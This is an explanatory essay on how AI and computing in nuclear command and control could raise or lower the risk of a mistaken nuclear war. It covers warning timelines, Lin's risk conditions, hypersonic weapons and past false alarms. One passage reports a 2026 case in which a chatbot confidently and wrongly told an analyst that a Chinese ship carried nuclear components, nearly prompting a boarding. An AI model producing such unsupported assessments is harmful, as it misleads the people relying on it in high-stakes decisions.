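# Military Computing, AI and the Risk of Nuclear Miscalculation

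## How a nuclear war could start by mistake, and where computers come in

Nuclear miscalculation is a decision to use nuclear weapons, or a step that leads to their use, based on a false belief about what an adversary is doing or intends. Governments have worried about it since the early Cold War, when bombers cut the warning of an attack to hours and missiles then cut it to minutes. No state can detect or answer a missile attack without machines. A state's nuclear command and control (often called NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links it uses to detect a nuclear attack and to order, release or hold back its own weapons. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s. States are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to it, and are adding AI even faster to the conventional forces and intelligence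 agencies around it. Whether AI makes a mistaken nuclear war more or less likely depends a good deal on the kind of mistake.

### Four routes to a mistaken war

A nuclear war could start by mistake in four ways, which writers on the subject often conflate. One is a false alarm, in which sensors or computers wrongly indicate an attack and a leader who believes the warning launches nuclear weapons in response. Faulty equipment has caused several false alarms, but none led to a launch.

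Leaders can misread an adversary's intentions even when every sensor works perfectly. Bombers may have moved and submarines sailed because the other side is running an exercise, or has gone on alert out of fear. A leader who mistakes this for preparation to attack may decide to strike first, and checking the equipment will not reveal the error.

In inadvertent escalation, a conflict grows more severe because one side did not foresee how its action would affect the other. Suppose that in a conventional war one state jams a satellite to disrupt the enemy army's communications, and the same satellite carries the enemy's nuclear orders. The enemy may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. In the United States, the satellites certified to carry nuclear orders do mostly carry conventional traffic, according to *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of American nuclear command, control and communications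 (NC3) for the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank.

A case from 2026 suggests how AI could start such a sequence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* relays a CNN account of an American intelligence analyst who, at the height of that year's war with Iran, asked a chatbot about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components. The analyst missed the error, used AI again to format the report and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials checked the report more closely and called off the operation. The story rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A boarding would more likely have caused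 a diplomatic quarrel than a war, but it would have put armed Americans aboard a ship from a nuclear-armed country because of a false report.

An accidental or unauthorised launch can happen without anyone holding a false belief, either because a component fails or because somebody without authority gets hold of the means to fire. Hays describes the "always/never" rule that American designers follow, under which the weapons must always be usable exactly as the president orders and never usable without that order.

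False alarms and misread intentions clearly count as miscalculation. Inadvertent escalation counts when a step towards nuclear use rests on a mistake about the other side, as when an army jams a satellite without foreseeing how the enemy will interpret it. An accidental or unauthorised launch is not in itself a miscalculation, but the state in the missile's path may well miscalculate by mistaking a single missile for the start of a deliberate attack.

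The routes can also reinforce each other. Hays imagines a European crisis in which diplomacy has collapsed, cyberattacks are disrupting military networks and Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles. American satellites then detect ambiguous heat signatures. Because the signatures would fit what everyone already feared, officers might be less likely to dismiss them than in a quiet month.

### From the sensor to the launch crew

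The American chain is the best documented. It begins with early warning, which uses satellites, radars and computers to detect missile launches and track missiles in flight. Infrared sensors in orbit pick up the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and large radars in Alaska, Greenland and England then track whatever comes over the Arctic. Warning is supposed to rest on independent sources, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Early warning has always depended on automation. Hays traces this automation from SAGE, the 1950s air-defence network whose computers turned radar returns into live tracks, through radars that filtered out clutter automatically, to the satellites of the 1970s, which matched infrared readings against the signature of a missile plume.

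Officers then have to decide what the tracks mean. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes today's systems as semi-automated: software detects and tracks, and human operators interpret. They may also draw on intelligence fusion, the combining of reports from many sensors and sources into one assessment. If the data look serious, officers hold a threat conference over secure lines, and if the signs firm up they move to a missile attack conference that plans the response. (When a training tape set off a false warning in 1979, the matter stopped short of that second call.)

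All of this has to happen within the warning time, which Hays puts at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for an attack by submarine-launched, regional or hypersonic missiles.

Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close at all times, carrying a briefcase with the war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his or her identity with codes from a card and chooses among options that Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of the nuclear forces, has planned in advance or adapted to the crisis. A leader with ten minutes left to decide would rely heavily on decision support, which is software that summarises, predicts or recommends while a person makes the decision.

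The Pentagon's command centre turns the choice into a short encrypted message and sends it over several channels at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines. Crews check the message against sealed codes. Two people must act together, and on most weapons an electronic lock prevents arming until it receives an authorised command. A ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, cannot turn back after launch.

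Computers are therefore used most at the two ends of the chain, where they process signals and carry messages, and less in the middle, where people judge whether an attack is real and what to do about it. AI could change a launch decision without being connected to a launch system, by changing what these people believe.

### Why some states might not wait

The importance of those minutes depends on a state's nuclear posture, meaning its nuclear forces, their readiness, the doctrine for using them and the arrangements for commanding them. A state with a launch-on-warning posture is prepared to fire its missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. A false alarm is most dangerous under this posture because the state does not wait for physical proof. The alternatives are to wait for the first explosions, or to ride out the whole attack and then respond. The United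 States deliberately does not publish which option it would choose, and Hays finds elements of all three in its plans.

Waiting until after a nuclear attack to respond makes sense only for a state with a second-strike capability, meaning it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Submarines hidden at sea usually provide this capability. A counterforce attack threatens it by targeting the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a reason to launch them early and to believe warnings of an attack quickly.

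American commanders see the readiness of their land-based missiles as protection. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, the Senate asked Correll, who has since become head of Strategic Command, whether the alert level should come down. He said no, arguing that missiles on alert discourage a counterforce strike because an enemy would need a full-scale attack on the American homeland to destroy them. Critics of high alert reply that the same readiness leaves less time to find out that a warning is false.

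### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about automation distinguish three levels of human control. With a human in the loop, the system acts only if a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no person has a chance to intervene. Automated nuclear response would belong in the last group, because once it was switched on, sensors and software could release nuclear weapons with no further human decision. People usually cite the Soviet Perimeter system as the historical example.

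A person is "in the loop" if they can say yes or no, however little they understand when they say it. An officer who has ninety seconds to approve a computer's finding is in the loop, but is also susceptible to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough.

### Rules, learned models and language models

"AI" covers different kinds of software. In a rule-based program, people write the instructions by hand. A simplified missile-warning rule might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a set brightness for a set number of seconds and moves along a rising path. Such a program goes wrong when its programmers failed to foresee something, such as sunlight glinting off clouds, but an engineer can then find the line of code that caused the error and change it.

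Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. Engineers collect recordings that people have labelled "missile" or "not a missile" and run them through a program containing many adjustable numbers. After each error, a training procedure shifts the numbers slightly, and over many rounds the program's outputs come to match the labels. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing such software for the US Space Force, which would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile. Armed forces want learned systems because they can pick up patterns that no programmer would have thought to write down.

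The drawback of learning a rule from data is that nobody can simply read the rule. What the system has learned is spread across thousands or billions of numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Researchers have tools for probing these numbers, but the tools give partial answers. Training also doesn't guarantee that a model will handle inputs unlike its training data, and it may give a wrong answer with the same high confidence as a right one. This is a problem for nuclear warning because, although engineers have recordings of missile tests and space launches and can simulate the rest, no one has a recording of a large nuclear attack.

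A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is also a learned system. Developers first train it on an enormous body of data, mostly text, to predict the next fragment of a word. They then train it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate well. The trained model can summarise a hundred intelligence reports or draft a list of options, but it can also produce a fluent statement that none of the reports supports. The chatbot's finding about the Chinese ship was such an error. Newer models make these errors less often, but still make them.

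Machine-learning systems also fit poorly with the military's process for approving nuclear equipment. America's missile-warning satellites have been certified to perform exactly as intended, but Hays argues that the certification process, built for closed systems, is strained as AI and many uncertified sensors join the network.

### How far AI had got by late 2026

Officials have said fairly little in public. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, his successor, Correll, said in an August 2026 speech that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would and can give leaders decision support and wargaming tools. Correll also said that AI will not replace humans for key decisions.

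In a procurement notice titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asks companies for AI that combines video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified reports into a picture of space and missile threats within five seconds of receiving the data. The alerts must suit an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or an automated workflow. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects the product with conventional missile defence, where operators in wars like those in Ukraine and Iran must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. Any use in nuclear warning is for now an inference, though a reasonable one to worry about, since missile defence and nuclear warning share sensors.

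The rest comes from informed outsiders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises an unclassified workshop of 30 specialists. It reports that rule-based software already combines data from several command centres for early warning. It also reports that the United States is "likely" exploring machine learning, but that its interest in generative AI, which includes language models, is unclear. Participants thought much of the existing equipment was too old to run modern AI. Hays adds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

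Two assessments from 2026 differ on AI's place in nuclear operations, largely because they count different things. Scharre and Depp (2026), both defence analysts, consider nuclear operations proper and judge that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Some work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security, calls AI's potential role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality". It includes the intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support that surround those operations. Its evidence comes mainly from conventional wars, so extending it to nuclear forces is again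 an inference, but a fairly safe one, because a president in a crisis would be reading reports from the same agencies.

Much less is public about other countries. Hays says the United States must anticipate increasingly sophisticated AI in Chinese and Russian NC3, but this is a planning assumption, not a finding. When asked how far rivals have got, Scharre and Depp point to China's 2024 agreement with the United States on human control of nuclear weapons, which reveals little about the software either side runs. The lack of information is also a danger. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that states would assume the worst and believe a rival had connected its warning sensors directly to its missiles.

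### What the two sides disagree about

The case for AI is that most routes to a mistaken war involve bad information and haste, and AI might reduce both. Software could check a suspected launch against thousands of known ones, or recognise that a warning comes from a failing sensor. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clear early enough for more people to confer for longer. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), which Scharre and Depp later revisited, adds that AI could make second-strike forces more resilient, which would weaken the motive to fire early.

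Sceptics doubt that faster analysis would give leaders more time to decide, because it may encourage faster decisions, and an adversary with the same tools moves faster too. Correll himself warned that adversaries' AI could compress decision timelines and raise the risk of escalation, Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports. Agahi separately objects that detecting a launch is easier than judging whether it is a genuine threat, which takes political and military context that an AI system may lack. AI also brings dangers that older software posed less or not at all, such as an enemy corrupting the training data, or a confident assessment whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct before the missiles would land. AI that helps an attacker find hidden missiles and submarines would also reduce the reassurance a country gets from being able to strike back after an attack.

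Neither camp has much direct evidence, since the systems are secret and no nuclear war has ever started by mistake. Both tend to overlook a point raised at the Federation of American Scientists workshop. A government can also give its leaders more time by changing its doctrine, and nobody had yet compared the benefits and risks of doing so with those of using AI.

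## What makes one military use of computing riskier than another

Software that predicts when an aircraft part will fail and software that recommends a response to an attack may use the same methods, but they differ in how much harm an error does and whether anyone has time to catch it. The risk also depends on the nuclear forces the software is used alongside, since a false warning that alarms one government for fifteen minutes could lead another to launch its weapons.

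### Lin's six conditions

The most practical checklist comes from Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Lin, a Stanford scholar of cyber policy, sets aside two extremes. Letting a computer decide to launch is absurd, and nobody minds if a nuclear headquarters uses a word processor that completes words automatically. For everything in between, Lin considers a use less risky if it meets one or more of six conditions:

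- The stakes are low, so a mistake does little harm.
- Companies already do something similar, which gives armed forces experience and measures of success to build on.
- People have enough time to review the output before anyone acts on it.
- There is a ground truth, meaning a known right answer against which to test the output.
- The AI is separable from the rest of the system, so that people and equipment can carry on competently without it.
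- Something independent of the AI can contain the worst results of a failure.

Lin illustrates containment with an extreme case. If AI caused the accidental launch of an intercontinental missile, a system with a separate way to disable the missile in flight would be less dangerous than one without it. Lin does not recommend either system.

Lin argues that the conditions cannot be added into a single score because they measure different things and have no common unit. For example, nobody can say how many extra minutes of review would make up for the lack of a ground truth. Lin would have officials look at which conditions are present and judge them together, on the principle that a use makes more sense the more conditions it meets.

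That principle nearly reintroduces the score. Counting conditions gives each the same weight, but a use that meets five and could lead to an uncontainable launch may well be worse than one that meets only two. The conditions also depend on each other, since an hour for review helps little if the officer has nothing to check the answer against. They are more useful as questions to ask about a proposal than as a way to score it.

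### Three uses compared

Predictive maintenance is Lin's example of a low-stakes use. A program learns from sensor readings and repair records which patterns come before a breakdown, so mechanics can replace a part shortly before it would have failed. Airlines do the same. Mechanics have days to consider a prediction and can remove the part to inspect it. Ordinary inspections should catch many of the program's errors, and if it stops working, mechanics can return to replacing parts on a fixed schedule. A wrong prediction usually wastes a spare part or grounds an aircraft, although the stakes would rise if the part belonged to a weapon's safety mechanism. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* similarly rates software that models how warheads age as less risky than AI in early warning or decision support. The main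 risk it identifies in the ageing models is that a poorly secured one could leak weapons data.

Planning a cruise missile's route before a war meets most of the conditions, with some reservations. The stakes are high because the missile may carry a nuclear warhead, but a bad route does not by itself cause a launch. Planners have months to review the output, and they can still draw routes without the software. They can test part of the output against a ground truth by calculating whether the missile has enough fuel and clears the hills, but they can't test how the enemy's defences will behave in a war that hasn't happened. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, warns that software trained on peacetime defences may fail if wartime defences turn out to be different. It also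 describes a planner who tells an AI to maximise the chance of destroying one target. The AI does so, but the resulting cloud of dust and fallout ruins other missions nearby.

The same planning software is riskier to use during a war than before it. Lin makes this point about target selection, where people can check a list drawn up in advance but don't have time to thoroughly review targets selected in real time.

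Recommending a course of action during a war does badly on almost every condition. Suppose a program advises a president to answer a strike on an airbase by attacking two of the enemy's. An error could be catastrophic, and the president may have only minutes to consider the advice. No company does anything closely comparable. There is no ground truth to check the advice against, because its quality depends on what the enemy intends and how it will react, and no one can rerun the war to see how the alternative would have turned out. The president's staff could in principle manage without the program, but McDonnell and colleagues warn that people who rely on such tools lose the skill to work without them. Once the president had accepted bad advice, little could contain the mistake. The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis notes in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that an American president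 can order a launch without anyone else's approval, and that nobody can revoke the order if the alarm proves false.

Even a correct answer can mislead. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader asking whether the evidence suggests that a nuclear attack is "likely". The software treats "likely" as a probability above 50 per cent and answers yes, and the leader concludes that the danger is much greater than the software calculated.

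Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, thinks military uses of computing should be compared with what leaders have now. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Ford (2026) says that, as he understands it, a president facing an attack warning would choose from a limited menu of prepared options, with very little chance to change them. Software that could work out what happens if the president spares a certain target might leave more room for human judgement. Ford grants that many advisers with days to think would probably do better, but no president will have that in a warning crisis. His objection exposes a gap in Lin's list, which ranks uses by their risk but leaves out the risk of going without them. The objection is more persuasive for software that calculates the consequences of an option than for software that picks one, because the calculation can be at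 least partly checked against physics and population data.

### Locks, codes and the people with access

Some computing exists to keep people from using a weapon. The plainest case is the permissive action link, an electronic lock on most American nuclear weapons. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of high alert, includes unlock codes among the contents of an American launch order. Under the procedure he describes, a crew would need the order before it could unlock its missiles. The lock does one narrow job with a known right answer, so engineers can test it thoroughly, and it needs no AI.

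Designers still face the "always/never" problem. A faulty lock can stop an authorised launch or permit an unauthorised one. Similarly, McDonnell and colleagues point out that a faulty biometric entry system, which recognises people by their faces or other physical traits, might keep the right people out of a weapons store or let the wrong people in.

Lin thinks AI could strengthen human control of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's Personnel Reliability Program continuously checks everyone who works with the weapons for signs that they are unfit to do so, including debt, drug use, heavy drinking, mental illness and security violations. These checks produce a lot of information, and AI could flag items for a person to examine. AI could also check people's identities at the door by comparing how they walk with a stored record.

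Screening meets several of Lin's conditions, since employers and banks use similar tools and a supervisor has time to look into a flag. Its weakness is the ground truth, because very few nuclear staff ever try to misuse a weapon. A program therefore has hardly any true cases to learn from, and most of the people it flags will be harmless. Recognising a face or a walk is easier to test, but guards may develop automation bias, so it is important to keep a second, separate check. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, likewise judge that AI for physical security has clear benefits and manageable risks, though they warn that it gives hackers new ways in.

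### How thirty minutes becomes seven

The time available for review depends as much on geography and nuclear posture as on software. The table below follows Blair's schedule for an American launch on warning of a Russian missile attack.

| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that North America is under attack |
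| 4–9 | Staff notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the attack and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates; ground radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon prepares and sends the order |
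| 20–22 | Crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has to decide by minute 17 if all the land-based missiles are to be gone by minute 27. Detection, phone calls and the briefing have already used up the first ten minutes. That leaves seven:

27 minutes of flight − 10 to detect and brief − 10 to order and launch = 7 minutes to decide.

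Other estimates differ mainly in what they count. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) reports that analysts give the president less than ten minutes, including time to take in the information and review the options. Lewis allows at best two or three minutes for weighing alternatives. Blair's schedule gives a similar figure, two minutes, if the president waits until minute 15 for the radars to confirm the attack.

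Because the twenty minutes of procedure hardly change, small differences elsewhere have large effects. An attack that arrived seven minutes sooner would leave the president no time to think, while cutting two minutes from the procedure would give the president over a quarter more time. This is why McDonnell and colleagues list faster attack assessment and faster transmission of orders among the ways AI could reduce nuclear risk. The possible savings are limited, however, because about half of the twenty minutes is spent getting people onto a call and getting missiles out of silos, which better analysis would do little to shorten.

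### States that can wait, and neighbours that cannot

This arithmetic matters only to a government that wants to fire before the warheads land. A 1968 history by the US Air Force's bomber and missile command, cited by the National Security Archive (2019), suggested that firing on warning, before impact, was the best military answer to Soviet submarines that could strike American missile silos. The option became part of the American war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

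A state that can retaliate after an attack has far less reason to act on an uncertain warning. Let p be the probability that the warning is real, L the harm of losing the land-based missiles if it is, and W the harm of starting a nuclear war if it isn't. On this simple reckoning, firing makes sense only if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader thinks a mistaken war would be ten times as bad as losing the missiles. The leader should then fire only if at least 91 per cent sure that the warning is real. If submarines can retaliate anyway, losing the missiles matters less, perhaps only a hundredth as much as a mistaken war, and the leader would need to be 99 per cent sure. Waiting does no harm if the alarm is false, and within half an hour explosions, or their absence, will show whether the warning was real.

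The same warning software, with the same error rate, can be tolerable in a state that plans to wait when warned of an attack but very dangerous in one that plans to fire. Lin similarly argues that a country that got rid of silo-based missiles vulnerable to a first strike would reduce the risk from false warnings, whatever software it used, because it would no longer face pressure to launch those missiles before they were destroyed. Lin takes no position on whether the United States should do this. The American debate has continued despite the country's missile submarines, partly because Cold War doctrine held that deterrence required the ability to answer even a massive attack that came with little warning.

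India and Pakistan have much less time. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a missile fired from inside Pakistan would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes, and an Indian one could reach Islamabad in under six. On Blair's American schedule, both would land while staff were still connecting the phone calls. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculates that the shortest missile flights between the two countries take about 300 seconds. It finds that radars and infrared satellites would each give roughly the same amount of warning, at best enough to confirm that the signal was genuine, leaving no time for leaders to consult or deliberate.

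They conclude that any response within the flight time would have to be predetermined and automatic, and that combining this with launch on warning would create a significant likelihood of accidental nuclear war. Better AI does not help much, since it cannot lengthen the flight time. Both governments can avoid the problem only by planning to retaliate after an attack, which requires weapons and leaders that can survive it. Short flight times also make other failures more alarming. *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, warns that if a cyberattack cut communications or cast doubt on warning data, leaders might act quickly for fear of being paralysed.

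### Do hypersonic weapons shorten the time further?

Many writers say that hypersonic weapons will take away most of the remaining time to decide. These weapons fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre on the way. The long-range kind, the boost-glide missile, is launched by a rocket and then glides unpowered to its target. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that AI-enabled control and navigation let these gliders steer around sensors, so defenders detect them late. It claims that the gliders cut a decision window of roughly 15 to 30 minutes to under ten.

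Part of this claim rests on a loose comparison. The 15 to 30 minutes include time to verify the attack, and Blair's schedule shows that ordinary missiles already leave less than 10 minutes for a decision.

The flight times don't support the claim either, at least over intercontinental distances. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) simulated a glider based on an American test vehicle and compared it with a ballistic missile on the same rocket. Air resistance slows a glider throughout its flight, and one that starts its glide at 6 kilometres a second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres. The glider arrived modestly sooner than a ballistic missile on a standard high arc, but later than one on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and shorter. Even a modest gain matters to a president with seven minutes, but an attacker who wants speed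 can gain more from a depressed trajectory. NTI estimates that a submarine-launched missile on such a path could reach the United States in about ten minutes.

Late detection is the stronger part of the argument. Because the Earth is curved, ground radars can't detect a low-flying glider until it is within a few hundred kilometres. But satellites can detect the launch, because the glider needs a large rocket, and they can detect the heat of its flight afterwards. In Tracy and Wright's model, older American warning satellites could detect a typical glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and newer ones could follow it almost all the way.

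On Blair's schedule, the satellite warning would still arrive at minute 1, but the radar confirmation due between minutes 10 and 15 might not, leaving officers without an independent check on whether the attack was real. They would also know less about where it was going, since the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on these weapons notes that a glider's intended target is harder to predict. A country without warning satellites might see nothing until the last few minutes. Slow weapons can cause the same problem if they are hard enough to detect. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast would probably escape detection for their entire flight.

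### What happens when the software works

Lin's conditions mostly concern software failures, but McDonnell and colleagues also consider the effects of software that works, so they view maintenance differently. They agree that replacing parts in time makes weapons more reliable, but it also keeps more missiles and bombers ready on any given day. They can't say how this would affect leaders' decisions to escalate, so they class maintenance among the uses whose effect on nuclear risk is uncertain.

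The two works also define risk differently. The CNA study counts a failed nuclear strike as a nuclear risk. A failed strike shows the intended victim that its enemy is willing to use nuclear weapons, which gives the victim a strong reason to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons before it tries again. By that definition, good maintenance reduces the risk of a failed strike, but its effect on another risk remains unclear.

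The CNA study takes the general view that the effect of many uses of AI depends on which state uses it, how and for what purpose. As a caution, it notes that scholars of international relations once tried to predict wars by classifying weapons as offensive or defensive, but largely gave up because they could not agree on the classifications. Barbed wire, for example, protects a defender's trench but also helps an attacker hold captured ground. AI is likely to be at least as hard to classify.

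This is probably right, but it gives little help to an official who has to approve or refuse a particular program. Lin's questions are more useful. The evidence behind both is thin. The CNA study drew on a literature review, a sketch of the AI-enabled forces that the United States, Russia and China might have around 2035, and two one-day workshops where experts discussed those forces. Lin's conditions are one scholar's reasoned judgement. Neither work tests whether uses that look safer by its standards cause fewer accidents. The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes some of the missing tests, in which tired, distracted or pressured operators would use AI tools, and testers would attack the tools to see how they and their operators react.

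Judging uses one at a time also misses the risks that come from connecting them. In one of McDonnell and colleagues' examples, a program that tracks enemy air defences goes wrong and sends its results to a second program that plans a bomber's route. Each program might have passed a review by itself. Reviewers applying Lin's separability condition would catch this only if they looked at the whole chain.

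The most serious omission from Lin's list is the adversary. Suppose AI allowed planners to destroy a target with a smaller nuclear weapon and very little fallout. They could develop the method in peacetime, review it at leisure and check much of it against physics, so it would do well on the list. Yet McDonnell and colleagues argue that it might make leaders more willing to use the weapon, and an adversary that learned of it would have reason to fear that. Hruby and Miller address this by rating each use's effect on strategic stability as well as its benefits and technical risks. They warn that the belief that a rival is researching AI-enabled tracking for missile defence could be destabilising, whether or not the tracking works.

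Lin recognizes the problem but treats it separately from the six conditions, which cover only the risks a state creates through its own use. In one of Lin's scenarios, a conflict escalates inadvertently even though there is no AI in nuclear command. An AI authorized to make non-nuclear attacks destroys satellites that serve both the enemy's nuclear and conventional forces. Ford considers this border between conventional and nuclear war more dangerous than AI inside nuclear command. Leaders in such a war are trying to win the battle while keeping the enemy from using nuclear weapons, and an AI trained for the battle may choose targets that make the enemy fear for its nuclear weapons.

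A government could try to reassure its rivals by telling them what its software does, but they would have trouble checking. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show what a program does. Lin doubts that even on-site inspectors could verify the government's claim, because a determined state could easily disguise what its code was for.

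## False alarms in missile warning

Early warning does badly on most of Lin's conditions. An error could start a nuclear war, officers have only minutes to find it, and there is no data from a real attack to test the system against. But early warning does have an operating record of more than sixty years. The American part of that record is unusually well documented because a run of false alarms in 1979 and 1980 forced the Pentagon to explain them to the president and Congress.

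### Five false alarms

On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland signalled a Soviet missile attack to NORAD, the American and Canadian command in Colorado that watches for attacks on North America. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) reports that the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. The radar had picked up the Moon rising over Norway. Its pulses took about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return, far longer than an echo from a missile takes, and the computer mistook the late echoes for those of much closer objects.

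NORAD had few ways to check the report. It had no working network of warning satellites, and Thule was the first site of the three-radar chain described in Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*. In the usual telling, a senior officer asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York for a United Nations meeting, where he was unlikely to be during a Soviet attack on America. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the alarm put NORAD on its maximum alert level, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) says only that the staff quickly realized it was false.

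The alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing because it came from software written to simulate an attack. According to the National Security Archive, 1,400 approaching Soviet missiles appeared on warning screens at NORAD, at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Most accounts blame a technician who loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* calls this a distortion and says engineers were testing NORAD's new computers with simulated attack data, which somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that nobody could reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but there was no money for one.

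The best account of how officers caught the error is Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter, included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Officers at SAC and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD's computers, and within sixty seconds they noticed that the two did not match. The warning satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected nothing, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The officers held a threat conference and concluded that the attack was not real less than six minutes after the first alarm. (The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, measured to NORAD's formal assessment that no attack was under way.) In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president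 would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

The alarms of June 1980 looked much less like an attack. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to act.

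Early on 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, then 200, and six minutes after the first report another 2,020. The Pentagon's screens later showed 220 missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of a Senate investigation, found that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. It still took 32 minutes to close the incident, during which bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. NORAD then installed a software check to catch the fault, but the check missed it when it recurred on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines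 again.

The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on the night of 26 September 1983. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) confirm that some Soviet leaders feared a Western first strike at the time. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the centre that received data from a new set of warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov decided in about five minutes to report a malfunction, because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and he did not much trust the new system. He had to decide before ground radars could have detected a missile, so they could not yet confirm his judgement. The story became public only after the Cold War and rests largely on Petrov's own account,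 so its details are less certain than those of the American alarms.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars, working properly, detected a research rocket rising off the coast of Norway. *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (Global Issues, 2019) reports that the radar picture resembled the first phase of an American attack, and that President Boris Yeltsin said he had activated the mobile system for commanding Russia's nuclear forces. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. A few more minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

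### The lesser alarms

Hart and Goldwater also counted the alarms that never made the news. Whenever a sensor picked up something unusual, duty officers compared notes in a missile display conference. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 of these for routine reasons, such as a change to a sensor's settings or a heat source that was clearly no threat. They held another 147, about one every four days, to evaluate something that might have been heading for North America.

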